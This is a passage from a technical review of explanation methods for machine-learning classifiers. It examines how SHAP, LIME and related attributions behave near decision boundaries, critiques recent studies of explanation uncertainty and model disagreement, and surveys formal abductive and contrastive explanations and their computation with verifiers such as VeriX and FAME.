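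*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and contrasts it with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which needs complex functions. As a remedy, the paper proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead of single ones.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, reach a related conclusion about rankings of overall feature importance. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be true to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and avoid ties. In their example, a lender's model uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, and income is the top feature in about half of the training runs with different random seeds. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so this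 limit often matters in practice. However, the result does not concern decision boundaries, and averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models largely removes the instability, though it leaves some features tied.

Trained models may well behave better than the worst cases, but a user who relies on this has to know how much better. In the curvature table, the same gradient locates the boundary to within 0.003 if β is 1, but does not guarantee that a boundary exists if β is 100. Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers with low curvature can be accurate. But the user usually gets no figure for curvature, depth or range of validity, and cannot work one out from the attribution.

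## What measurements show about reliability near the boundary

Several research groups have measured when the attributions of trained classifiers are uncertain, unstable or inconsistent between models, and they often describe the bad cases as near a decision boundary. But hardly any measured how far an input was from the boundary, so most of their evidence is about irregularity, uncertainty or the size of the score.

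### Uncertainty from the shape of the boundary

Hill and colleagues assume that an input's explanation is a good guide to its neighbour's if the decision boundary near them is smooth, and a poor guide if it winds. Their method, Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty (GPEC), uses this assumption to calculate how uncertain an explanation is.

GPEC first collects points on the boundary. For neural networks, it uses adversarial attacks to find pairs of inputs with different labels, then repeatedly halves the line between each pair to find where the label changes. It estimates d, the distance along the boundary between two of these points, by linking neighbouring points into a network and finding the shortest route. The similarity of two boundary points is exp(−λd). The similarity of two inputs, k(x, x′), is a weighted average of these similarities over pairs of boundary points, one for each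 input. A point at distance r from its input has a weight proportional to exp(−ρr²).

The last step fits a Gaussian process to the explanations of a set of inputs X. This is a statistical model that predicts the explanation of a new input x from the known explanations, relying most on similar inputs. The variance of the prediction is the GPEC uncertainty:

V(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

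K contains the similarities among the explained inputs. σ² is the variance of the explanation across repeated runs of the explainer on the same input, and it is 0 for gradients.

With λ = 1, two points one unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37. On the wavy boundary b = 0.1 sin(20a), the path along the boundary between two such points is about 1.7 units long, so their similarity is 0.18. If one point has a known, noise-free explanation, the uncertainty at the other is 1 − 0.37² = 0.86 on the straight boundary and 0.97 on the wavy one.

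Hill and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the similarity, as their method requires. In their abstract, they write the opposite, that similarity increases with the complexity of the boundary. Their proof covers only small values of ρ, for which the weights spread over much of the boundary, though the theorem is broader.

The formula for V includes the noise in the explanations but not the explanations themselves. So when λ and ρ are fixed in advance, as in the experiments, GPEC gives gradients the same uncertainty as a method that returns the same explanation for every input. Distance to the boundary also has no effect when the boundary is straight. For an input at distance D, every boundary point's weight is multiplied by exp(−ρD²), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. GPEC therefore measures how irregular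 the boundary is, combined with how many similar inputs already have explanations.

One experiment used an artificial boundary that oscillates faster and faster towards the centre. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest there, while three rival estimates stayed nearly flat. Another made real classifiers simpler by penalizing complexity during training, and recorded the average uncertainty:

| Data | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
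|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 | 1.177 | 1.158 |
| Online shoppers | 0.209 | 0.123 | 0.092 |
| German credit | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.236 | 0.157 | 0.078 |
| Clothing images | 0.378 | 0.187 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

GPEC's uncertainty fell in every row, though barely on CIFAR-10. The uncertainty from BayesLIME, a version of LIME that estimates its own sampling error, hardly changed on the census data but fell by 70% on the digits, slightly more than GPEC's.

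These results confirm that GPEC responds to complexity, as Hill and colleagues designed it to. They don't show that explanations with high GPEC uncertainty are wrong more often, because the experiments never compared that uncertainty with the explanations' actual error. The experiments also didn't compare inputs at different distances from equally smooth boundaries.

In a case study on diabetes, BayesLIME gave overnight hospital stays a large weight for patients with two stays but almost none for patients with three or four. GPEC marked these explanations as uncertain. Hill and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few such patients and that the classifier overfitted, so a shortage of data may have made the boundary irregular.

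### Withholding the most uncertain explanations

Mikriukov and colleagues measured uncertainty as variation within the model. They used four tabular datasets and five types of classifier: logistic regression, random forests, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees. For a random forest, uncertainty is the variance of the predicted probability across its 100 trees, and for the neural network, it is the variance across 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. They proposed computing explanations only where this uncertainty is low, or using a more thorough method where it is high.

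To test the idea, they added ten levels of noise to 500 test inputs and compared the feature rankings before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Classifier and method | Data | All explanations | Least uncertain 50% | Least uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
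| | Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| | Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Neural network, LIME | Wine | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| | Beans | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| | Rice | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.828 |

If no features are tied, a τ of 0.740 means that 87% of feature pairs kept their order. Withholding half the explanations for the wine forest raised this only to 89%. For the beans, the share rose from 91% to 97%. For the neural network on wine, agreement fell at every step. Mikriukov and colleagues call this result nearly constant, and the fall is small compared with the spread between cases, but the filter clearly did not help.

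They also counted an explanation as stable if its τ was at least 0.7. Their precision and recall figures imply that when the filter withheld half of the forests' explanations, most of those withheld were stable (55% for wine, 63% for beans and 75% for rice). Withholding only the most uncertain explanations works much better on some data. For beans, only about 10% of the most uncertain tenth were stable, so high uncertainty can be a good warning.

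Part of the improvement may come from mixing noise levels. Noisier copies of an input tend to have both higher uncertainty and less similar rankings, so the filter can succeed by removing the noisiest copies rather than the most fragile cases. The same problem affects the strong negative correlations that Mikriukov and colleagues report between average uncertainty and average stability across noise levels, including a perfect −1 for images of tomato leaves. Any quantity that rises steadily with noise, even the distance the noise moved the input, would give the same result.

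A better test grouped inputs by their uncertainty, then added the same amount of noise to every group, so noise can't explain differences between the groups. At all three noise levels, on the wine, beans and rice datasets, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group and by far the least stable in the high-uncertainty group.

Closeness to the boundary might explain this, though. If each tree in a forest votes 0 or 1, and a share p votes 1, the variance across trees is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the vote is evenly split, which is also where the score meets the threshold, and it falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. Trees that return intermediate probabilities have a lower variance, but it is still strongly connected to closeness. Disagreement within a forest therefore partly reflects how close the score is to the threshold, and Mikriukov and colleagues did not measure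 distance to the boundary.

### Unstable rankings with a straight boundary

Rank agreement can be low near the threshold even without an irregular boundary or an uncertain model. In the earlier example, the linear score is 2a + b − 3 and both features average 1. The applicant at (1.2, 0.8) has a score of 0.2 and SHAP scores of 0.4 and −0.2. A second applicant at (3, 2) has a score of 5 and SHAP scores of 4 and 1. If both features receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the order of the features by absolute SHAP score changes in about 18% of noisy copies of the first applicant and practically never for the second. The average τ is 0.63 for the first and 1 for the second, although every SHAP score is exact and the same noise changes both applicants' SHAP scores by the same amounts.

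The reason is that the first applicant's SHAP scores are close in size. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a stability measure that accounts for such gaps. For two attributions, it divides the area their distributions share by the total area they cover, then subtracts the result from 1. For normal distributions with equal spread, the measure is 0.81 if their means are two standard deviations apart and 0.15 if they are a fifth of one apart. Adding features while keeping the attributions between 0 and 0.4 crowds the attributions together, so rankings become harder to reproduce even if the boundary doesn't change.

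The stability of SHAP scores also depends on which output they explain. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), SHAP scores can be stable only if the model's output is stable, because they must add up to that output minus its average. If the output differs by 0.6 between two neighbours and there are three features, at least one SHAP score must differ by 0.2 or more. Suppose the linear score is the logarithm of the odds of approval. A small step then changes the probability 37 times as much at (1.2, 0.8) as at (3, 2), but changes the log-odds by the same amount at both. SHAP scores for the probability will therefore tend to change more near this threshold than far from it, while those for the log-odds will not.

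*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports that, for random forests, about 52% of the variation in its index of SHAP stability was shared with the stability of the prediction itself. For boosted trees, only 11–20% was shared. The main results of Mikriukov and colleagues come from random forests, where the smoothness or steepness of the model's score can apparently account for much of what looks like a property of the explanation.

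### Feature removal and borderline cases

Mikriukov and colleagues also concluded that explanations are less faithful where uncertainty is high. They set the one to five features with the highest SHAP scores to their median values and measured the squared change in the log-odds. The change was much larger for the least uncertain inputs, which they took as evidence that SHAP had found the features that mattered for those inputs.

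Borderline cases can fail this test even when their attributions are correct. In the linear example, replacing feature a with its median of 1 moves the first applicant's score from 0.2 to −0.2 and the second applicant's from 5 to 1. The squared changes are 0.16 and 16, so the second explanation appears a hundred times better. But SHAP ranked the features correctly for both applicants, and only the first applicant's label changed.

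A borderline applicant can have large attributions if they cancel. At (3, −2.8), the score is again 0.2, but the SHAP values are 4 and −3.8. Replacing a alone changes the score by 4, while replacing both features changes it by only 0.2. As more features are replaced, the change approaches the difference between the input's score and a typical input's score. The rice data have only seven features, so replacing five of them probably measures mostly how extreme the prediction was. Comparing the effect of replacing top-ranked features with that of replacing randomly chosen features in the same input would have avoided this problem.

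A second test added random noise features to the data, retrained the classifiers and measured the share of SHAP attribution that went to the original features. The share was higher for inputs with low uncertainty. A share is less sensitive to the size of the score, but still depends on it. If a noise feature contributes 0.1 to both applicants' scores, the original features get 86% of the attribution for the first and 98% for the second. Also, if a classifier has learned to use noise, a correct explanation will attribute some of the score to noise. The test is evidence that uncertain predictions depend more on irrelevant features, but the fault may be in the classifier and not in SHAP.

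### Comparisons that come closer to measuring distance

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same inputs and trained models and measured how much the explanations differed. Explanations generally varied more for borderline predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). But the feature rankings for confident predictions sometimes differed about as much as random rankings would, and on a credit dataset they could vary more than those for borderline predictions.

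Hwang and colleagues attribute the instability of confident predictions to small attributions with small gaps between them. This fits the linear example because SHAP measures differences from the average score, not from the threshold. The two happen to coincide in that example, but if few borrowers default, a confident prediction of "no default" lies near the average and can have tiny SHAP scores, while a borderline prediction needs large ones. The experiment tests only how SHAP's sampling error varies with the score's closeness to the threshold, not how explanations change between neighbouring inputs.

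Zhu and colleagues measured how far each input was from the closest training example with another label, which comes closer to measuring distance from the boundary. On ten datasets, inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty were closer to such examples, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89 for the study's most local measure of uncertainty. In most datasets, these inputs also had less stable SHAP scores, though the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. Excluding the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty narrowed the range to −0.05 to 0.68. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing counterfactuals where aleatoric uncertainty is high, attributions where it is low, and neither where epistemic uncertainty is high.

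Zhu and colleagues did not measure the correlation between distance from the boundary and SHAP's instability, so their results do not show that closeness makes SHAP unstable. On the heart disease data, aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of −0.79 with distance and 0.21 with instability, which is compatible with any correlation between distance and instability from −0.77 to 0.43. The classifier also limits what one can infer. It takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples, so with two classes its score has only eight possible values and jumps between them, both near the boundary and away from it.

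### Disagreement among accurate models

An explanation may be stable for one classifier and still change if the developer chooses another that works equally well. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study then made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP rankings, using test cases that all five models labeled the same way. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In one criminal justice example, the main reason for a high-risk label was prior convictions under boosted trees and age under logistic regression.

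Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation over all pairs of models, and tested it by computing the score from four models and checking whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether another model would give a similar explanation, although the thresholds and the test results come from the same datasets.

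The claim that the type of model causes the disagreement is less well supported. A controlled comparison found perfect agreement between XGBoost boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably reproduces the same model. The study also used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression. With LIME, which works the same way for both, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 on the five datasets tested.

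Thackshanaramana suggests that disagreement between explanations is concentrated near decision boundaries that the models place differently, but reports no distances. The study included only test cases where all five models agreed on the label, 68.3% on average. This makes such an effect harder to find, because the excluded cases must include many inputs that lie between one model's boundary and another's. The 35.4% is therefore mainly evidence that explanations can differ even when the models agree on the label. Two different explanations can also both be correct, each for its own model. The difference matters little to an applicant who wants to know how the lender's classifier works, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who treats the explanation as a fact about the world.

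### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in the Explanation Reliability Index. For each kind of small change, they compute the average distance Δ between the explanations before and after, and define the index as

1/(1 + Δ)

The changes include input noise, duplicated features, further training, data shifts and the passage of time. An index of 1 means the explanation did not change.

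A method that always returns the same list gets a perfect score on this index, as it does on other measures of stability. When Sengupta and colleagues tested such a method, a linear model trained on the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in the outcome. A linear model trained on features chosen by multiplying the gradient by the input explained 87%, but that method's index for stability over time was 0.21. The index can also depend on the scale of the classifier's score. If Δ is the ordinary distance between lists of SHAP values and equals 0.2, the index is 0.83. Multiplying the classifier's score by ten raises Δ to 2 and lowers the index to 0.33, although the labels and the decision boundary stay the same.

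Some of the published values need checking. For SHAP on activity data from motion sensors, the reported distance Δ between stages of training is −0.2885, but a distance can't be negative. This value would also give an index of 1.41, above the supposed maximum. The main results are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether reliability was lower for inputs near the boundary.

### An experiment to separate the three causes

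Artificial classifiers would let researchers vary an input's distance from the boundary and the boundary's irregularity independently. For example, a classifier could score inputs with features a and b as c · (b − A sin(20a)). Increasing A makes the boundary more irregular, and moving the input changes its distance from the boundary. Changing c changes the score without moving the boundary, so researchers could separate the effect of a small score from that of a short distance. For each combination, they could compute the distance and direction to the nearest point on the boundary and compare them with the attribution.

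The gradient and exact SHAP scores depend only on the trained classifier and, for SHAP, the population used for averaging. What other models might have learned does not affect them, so epistemic uncertainty can predict unstable attributions only because it tends to accompany some property of the classifier, such as a winding boundary or a steep score. In a random forest, the disagreeing trees are part of the classifier, but they affect the attribution only through their combined score.

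The second stage would therefore train perhaps 20 networks on each of several datasets, some with plentiful data and some with little. For every test input, researchers would search for the nearest boundary point of one network, measure the curvature there as Paiton and colleagues did, and compute the disagreement among all the networks. They would then compare inputs that differ in one property and match in the others:

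| Property under test | What differs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | distance to the boundary | curvature, disagreement among networks |
| Irregularity | curvature of the nearest boundary | distance, disagreement among networks |
| Epistemic uncertainty | disagreement among networks | distance, curvature |

The inputs should also be matched on the steepness of the score and the gaps between attributions, since either can change rankings on its own. Running LIME and sampled SHAP several times on each input would show how much of the variation is sampling error.

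Three outcomes need separate measurements: how much the attribution changes under slight noise, whether it points towards the nearest point on the decision boundary, and whether retrained networks give the same attribution. Wang and colleagues regard the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier's label, so it is a natural reference for testing where an attribution points. It would be an unfair reference for SHAP if the purpose were to explain how the classifier's output differs from its output for an average case.

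A single combined measure of reliability would be misleading. In the wavy classifier, being closer to the boundary doesn't affect the gradient's stability, but it makes the gradient point more accurately toward the nearest point on the boundary. Higher waves reduce both stability and accuracy. Agreement between retrained networks depends on how consistently they learn the waves, and uncertainty should matter most for this agreement.

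Trained networks may not follow this pattern, and the matching could fail if nearly all inputs close to a boundary also have high curvature and high disagreement. A warning based on any one of the three would then flag mostly the same inputs, but researchers still could not tell which property made the explanations unstable. If matched inputs are common and distance has no effect on stability, warning about every borderline decision would be misplaced, and developers should measure curvature instead.

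## Explanations that logic can guarantee

Besides testing attributions, researchers can address their unreliability by computing explanations that come with a proof. In *formal explainability*, they translate the classifier into equations or logical rules and prove which features are enough to keep the label and which are enough to change it. These proofs concern the label rather than the score, so they describe the decision boundary directly.

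### Sets that keep or change the label

Marques-Silva and Huang define two kinds of explanation for a classifier κ and an input v. An *abductive explanation* is a set X of features for which

κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that matches v on all features in X

and which loses this property if any feature leaves the set. A *contrastive explanation* is a set Y of features for which

κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some input x that matches v on all features outside Y

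and which likewise loses its property if any feature leaves. In words, the features in an abductive explanation guarantee the label whatever values the others take, and those in a contrastive explanation can change the label while the others stay the same.

Suppose a lender approves an application if the applicant has a guarantor (a = 1), or has both a permanent job (b = 1) and savings (c = 1).

| Applicant (a, b, c) | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
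|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | approve | {a} and {b, c} | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| (0, 1, 1) | approve | {b, c} | {b} and {c} |
| (0, 0, 0) | refuse | {a, b} and {a, c} | {a} and {b, c} |

The first applicant would be refused only after losing the guarantor and either the job or the savings. The second has no guarantor, so would be refused after losing either the job or the savings. For the third, the contrastive explanations are two options for recourse: finding a guarantor, or getting a job and building up savings.

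The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the distance to the boundary, counted in features that have to change. It is two for the first applicant and one for the second. Marques-Silva and Huang prove that a contrastive explanation with k features always corresponds to an input with a different label exactly k changes away. The size of an abductive explanation does not measure this distance. The shortest one in the table, {a}, belongs to the applicant farthest from the boundary.

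A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. For (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant and none is necessary. For (0, 1, 1), b and c are necessary and a is irrelevant. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the label.

### One feature at a time

Thirty features can form more than a billion sets, but finding one abductive explanation takes only 30 checks. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start with every feature fixed at its current value and free the features one at a time. After each step they run a solver, software that either finds an input that meets given conditions or proves that none exists. If the solver finds an input with a different label, they fix the feature again; otherwise it stays free. The features still fixed at the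 end form an abductive explanation.

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), taking the features in alphabetical order gives the following steps:

| Free features | Can the label change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | no, since b and c are still 1 | a stays free |
| a, b | yes, at (0, 0, 1) | fix b again |
| a, c | yes, at (0, 1, 0) | fix c again |

The explanation is {b, c}. In the reverse order, c and b stay free and the algorithm returns {a}. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the label, so a feature that had to stay fixed early in the pass must still be fixed at the end.

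To find a contrastive explanation instead, one starts with every feature free and fixes each in turn, unless doing so would prevent the label from changing. For (1, 1, 1) in alphabetical order, fixing a would guarantee approval, so a stays free. Fixing b leaves a refusal possible, so b is fixed. Fixing c as well would guarantee approval, so c stays free. The explanation is the set of features left free, {a, c}.

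The two kinds of explanation determine each other. An abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the label could change while the supposedly sufficient features kept their values. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Huang trace this relationship, called *minimal hitting set duality*, to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. For (1, 1, 1), the contrastive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}, and the minimal sets that share a feature with both are the abductive explanations {a} and {b, c}.

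By duality, abductive explanations also give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Changing the label requires changing at least one feature from every abductive explanation. {a} and {b, c} share no feature, so changing a single feature cannot flip the label. More generally, if there are k abductive explanations and no two share a feature, the boundary is at least k feature changes away.

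### Formal feature attribution

An input can have a very large number of abductive explanations. If its contrastive explanations are 20 separate pairs of features, each abductive explanation must contain one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million. Each is true, but which one a person sees depends on the order in which the algorithm happened to free the features.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define a feature's *formal feature attribution* as the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. They also define a weighted version in which each feature in an explanation of length n counts 1/n. The table compares both with two kinds of Shapley value for the applicant (1, 1, 1). The corrected SHAP score, which Létoffé and colleagues proposed, credits a feature when fixing it makes the label certain.

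| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted by length | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Corrected SHAP score | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| SHAP score of the label | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The SHAP scores are calculated assuming that all eight combinations of features are equally likely. The average label is then 5/8, and the scores divide the remaining 3/8 among the features.

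Formal feature attribution is easy to explain to an applicant, and it is zero for exactly the irrelevant features. But here it scores the three features equally, which is hard to accept. The guarantor is enough for approval alone, while the job and the savings are enough only together, and every change that leads to a refusal includes losing the guarantor. The other three measures all rank the guarantor (a) first.

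Weighting by length doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose that the lender approves applicants with a guarantor, and also those with a job and at least one of four kinds of savings. An applicant with all of these has five abductive explanations: the guarantor alone, and the job with each kind of savings. The guarantor gets 1/5 and the job 4/5 without weighting, or 1/5 and 2/5 with it. The guarantor is enough for approval by itself, but the job gets more credit because it can be paired with any of the four kinds of savings. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, call formal feature attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence. It treats all minimal explanations equally, but that is itself a choice, and in this example it ranks the job above the guarantor.

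SHAP compares a case with a population, and it is no better at measuring what secures the decision. For the applicant (0, 1, 1), it gives 0.292 to each of b and c, but also −0.208 to a, which plays no part in securing the approval. Formal feature attribution gives 0 to a and 1 to each of b and c, which matches the fact that changing either b or c alone would cause a refusal. Near a boundary, the contrastive explanations themselves are more useful than any of these scores because they show which features have to change together.

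### How far LIME and SHAP depart from it

Yu and colleagues computed exact formal feature attributions for boosted trees on eleven tabular datasets and compared the rankings with those from LIME and SHAP, ignoring the signs of the scores. They did the same for images of digits and chest X-rays reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, and for logistic regression models that predict whether a change to a program will introduce a defect. The table shows the range of average rank correlations (Kendall's τ).

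| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tabular datasets | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| 3 sets of small images | −0.33 to −0.02 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| 2 software-defect datasets | −0.08 to 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.00 |

On tabular data, LIME and SHAP show almost no agreement with formal feature attribution. Yu and colleagues conclude that both methods are "quite erroneous", but this follows only if they should estimate formal feature attribution. The results for logistic regression suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how the methods define a feature's importance. Logistic regression has a flat boundary and is among the easiest classifiers for SHAP to describe, yet its SHAP rankings agree with formal feature attribution no better than those for boosted trees.

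The linear score 2a + b − 3 shows how this can happen. If both features range from 0 to 2, the only abductive explanation for the applicant at (1.2, 0.8) is {a, b}, so both features get an attribution of 1. The SHAP scores of 0.4 and −0.2 are just as exact, but they rank a above b.

Some disagreements are more serious. Yu and colleagues describe a small boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one man with a bachelor's degree, the abductive explanations are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. LIME and SHAP both give a non-zero score to his family relationship, which is irrelevant, and neither ranks education first, although it is the only feature in both explanations. Anyone who used those scores to choose which facts to verify could check one that doesn't affect the guarantee.

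The same example shows that an abductive explanation reveals little about margins. The man's score is −0.407, and a score below 0 means a predicted income under $50,000. If education and working hours stay fixed, the other features can raise the score to at most −0.001. The guarantee therefore holds by only 0.001, and the explanation would be the same if the worst case were −0.4.

Exact attributions are hard to compute because doing so requires counting all the abductive explanations. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, prove that this counting is #P-hard even when all the contrastive explanations are known and contain two features each. #P-hardness is usually considered stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. Their proof treats the features as points in a network and each contrastive explanation as a link between two of them.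 The abductive explanations are then the minimal sets of points that touch every link, and counting such sets is known to be hard.

An approximation can still be useful. On the small images, rankings based on the explanations found in ten seconds had correlations of 0.49 to 0.58 with the exact rankings, rising to 0.80 to 0.92 after 20 minutes. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey could not compute exact values for full-size images with 784 pixels, so they used the result after two hours as the reference. This comparison favours their method because the two-hour collection includes the explanations found in the first ten seconds.

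### Explanations within a radius

Abductive explanations normally have to hold for every possible input, however far from the original. Like the corrected SHAP scores, they therefore don't reflect how close the original is to the decision boundary. With the linear score, {a, b} is the only abductive explanation both at (1.2, 0.8) and at (1.4, 1.4), which is farther from the boundary. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore consider only inputs within a distance ε of the original and otherwise keep the definitions unchanged. Duality still holds within this radius.

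The next table applies their definitions to the applicant at (1.2, 0.8), with ε as the largest change allowed in any one feature.

| Radius ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.067 | none | the empty set |
| 0.067 to 0.1 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | {a} | {a} |
| above 0.2 | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |

When ε is below 0.067, no allowed change can flip the label, so no feature has to stay fixed. At a slightly larger radius, the label flips only if both features fall, and fixing either one prevents this. Once ε exceeds 0.1, feature a alone can flip the label. For the applicant at (1.4, 1.4), the sets appear in the same order, but at radii of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The radius at which the explanation stops being empty is the distance to the boundary, so computing explanations at a series of radii shows how close the applicant is to it, which an unrestricted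 explanation does not.

Results at a single radius can be misleading. At 0.15, the explanation {a} correctly implies that b can't flip the label alone, but at 0.2 it can. The number of abductive explanations can fall as the radius grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never does. It falls from two to one in the table, and it also falls in one of their own examples. They do establish that a set of features that can flip the label within one radius can also flip it within any larger one.

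A restricted explanation can be much shorter than an unrestricted one. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier that gives the label 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), an unrestricted explanation needs all three features, because x₂ or x₃ could otherwise be large enough to change the label. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, since x₂ + x₃ can then reach only 3, while 4x₁ stays at 4.

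These explanations are most useful near a boundary. If the nearest boundary lies outside the radius, the explanation is empty and shows only that the label is robust within that radius. If a boundary lies inside the radius, the explanation contains at least one feature, and if each feature can flip the label on its own, it contains all of them. Restricting the distance also makes explanations easier to compute. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, software that decides whether a classifier has adversarial examples can serve as the solver. Computing an explanation then takes roughly one robustness check per feature.

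### From small networks to larger ones

The amount of computation these checks require has been the main obstacle to using them on neural networks. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit for unrestricted explanations at networks with a few tens of ReLU units. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) reports practical running times for nearest-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored examples. These sizes are also small by current standards.

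*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the one-at-a-time algorithm within a radius to neural networks that classify images. It treats each pixel as a feature and uses the network verifier Marabou as the solver. Whenever Marabou finds that a pixel must stay fixed, it also returns an image that the network labels differently, so each pixel in the explanation comes with a counterfactual. VeriX first tries to free the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when altered. On the MNIST handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels with this order, compared with 294 with a random order.

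VeriX took 175 seconds to explain each digit when every pixel could change by up to 5%, and 854 seconds to explain each traffic sign (from the GTSRB collection) when every pixel could change by up to 0.5%. The traffic sign explanations averaged 357 pixels. A faster verifier that sometimes fails to reach a conclusion cut the time for digits to 106 seconds but increased the size of the explanations to 331 pixels. The guarantee still holds because VeriX keeps every pixel for which the check is inconclusive, although some may be unnecessary.

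Wu and colleagues compare VeriX favourably with Anchors. Anchors' explanations for digits averaged 495 pixels, and only 37 of 100 kept the label when the researchers combined each with 1,000 other images. VeriX scores 100% in the same table, but on a different test. Its proof covers changes of at most 5% per pixel, which are much smaller than replacing the background with another image. VeriX's explanations are also smaller partly because this test is less demanding. For one image of a zero, the explanation shrank steadily as Wu and colleagues reduced the change allowed per pixel from 100% to 5%, and at 1% it was empty.

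Checking pixels one at a time is slow, and pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), freeing either a or b alone is safe, but freeing both makes a refusal possible. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and splits any batch that fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates which batches to free. For every rival class, it computes a linear upper limit on how far the rival's score could exceed the present class's score within the radius. Each pixel makes a separate worst-case contribution to this limit. FAME can free any batch of pixels whose combined contributions keep every rival's score below the present class's. It then recomputes the limits, which are now tighter, and looks for another batch.

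The limits are conservative, so the result may include unnecessary pixels. An optional last step uses VeriX+ to remove them. The table gives the average number of pixels and time per explanation for two fully connected and two convolutional networks, with changes of up to 5% for digits and 1% for signs.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
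| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. The exception was the fully connected network for signs, although the paper's text claims smaller explanations on all four. On that network, a single round of batch freeing left 243 pixels and repeated rounds left 333, which is odd because another round can only free more pixels. The exact last step removed very few pixels for the time it took. On the convolutional network for signs, it took 131 seconds and removed no pixels on average.

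The averages cover only images with a boundary within the radius, which are the cases that need an explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, which they believe are the first formal explanations for such an architecture. The network is still far smaller than the image classifiers in common use.

### Formulas that follow the boundary

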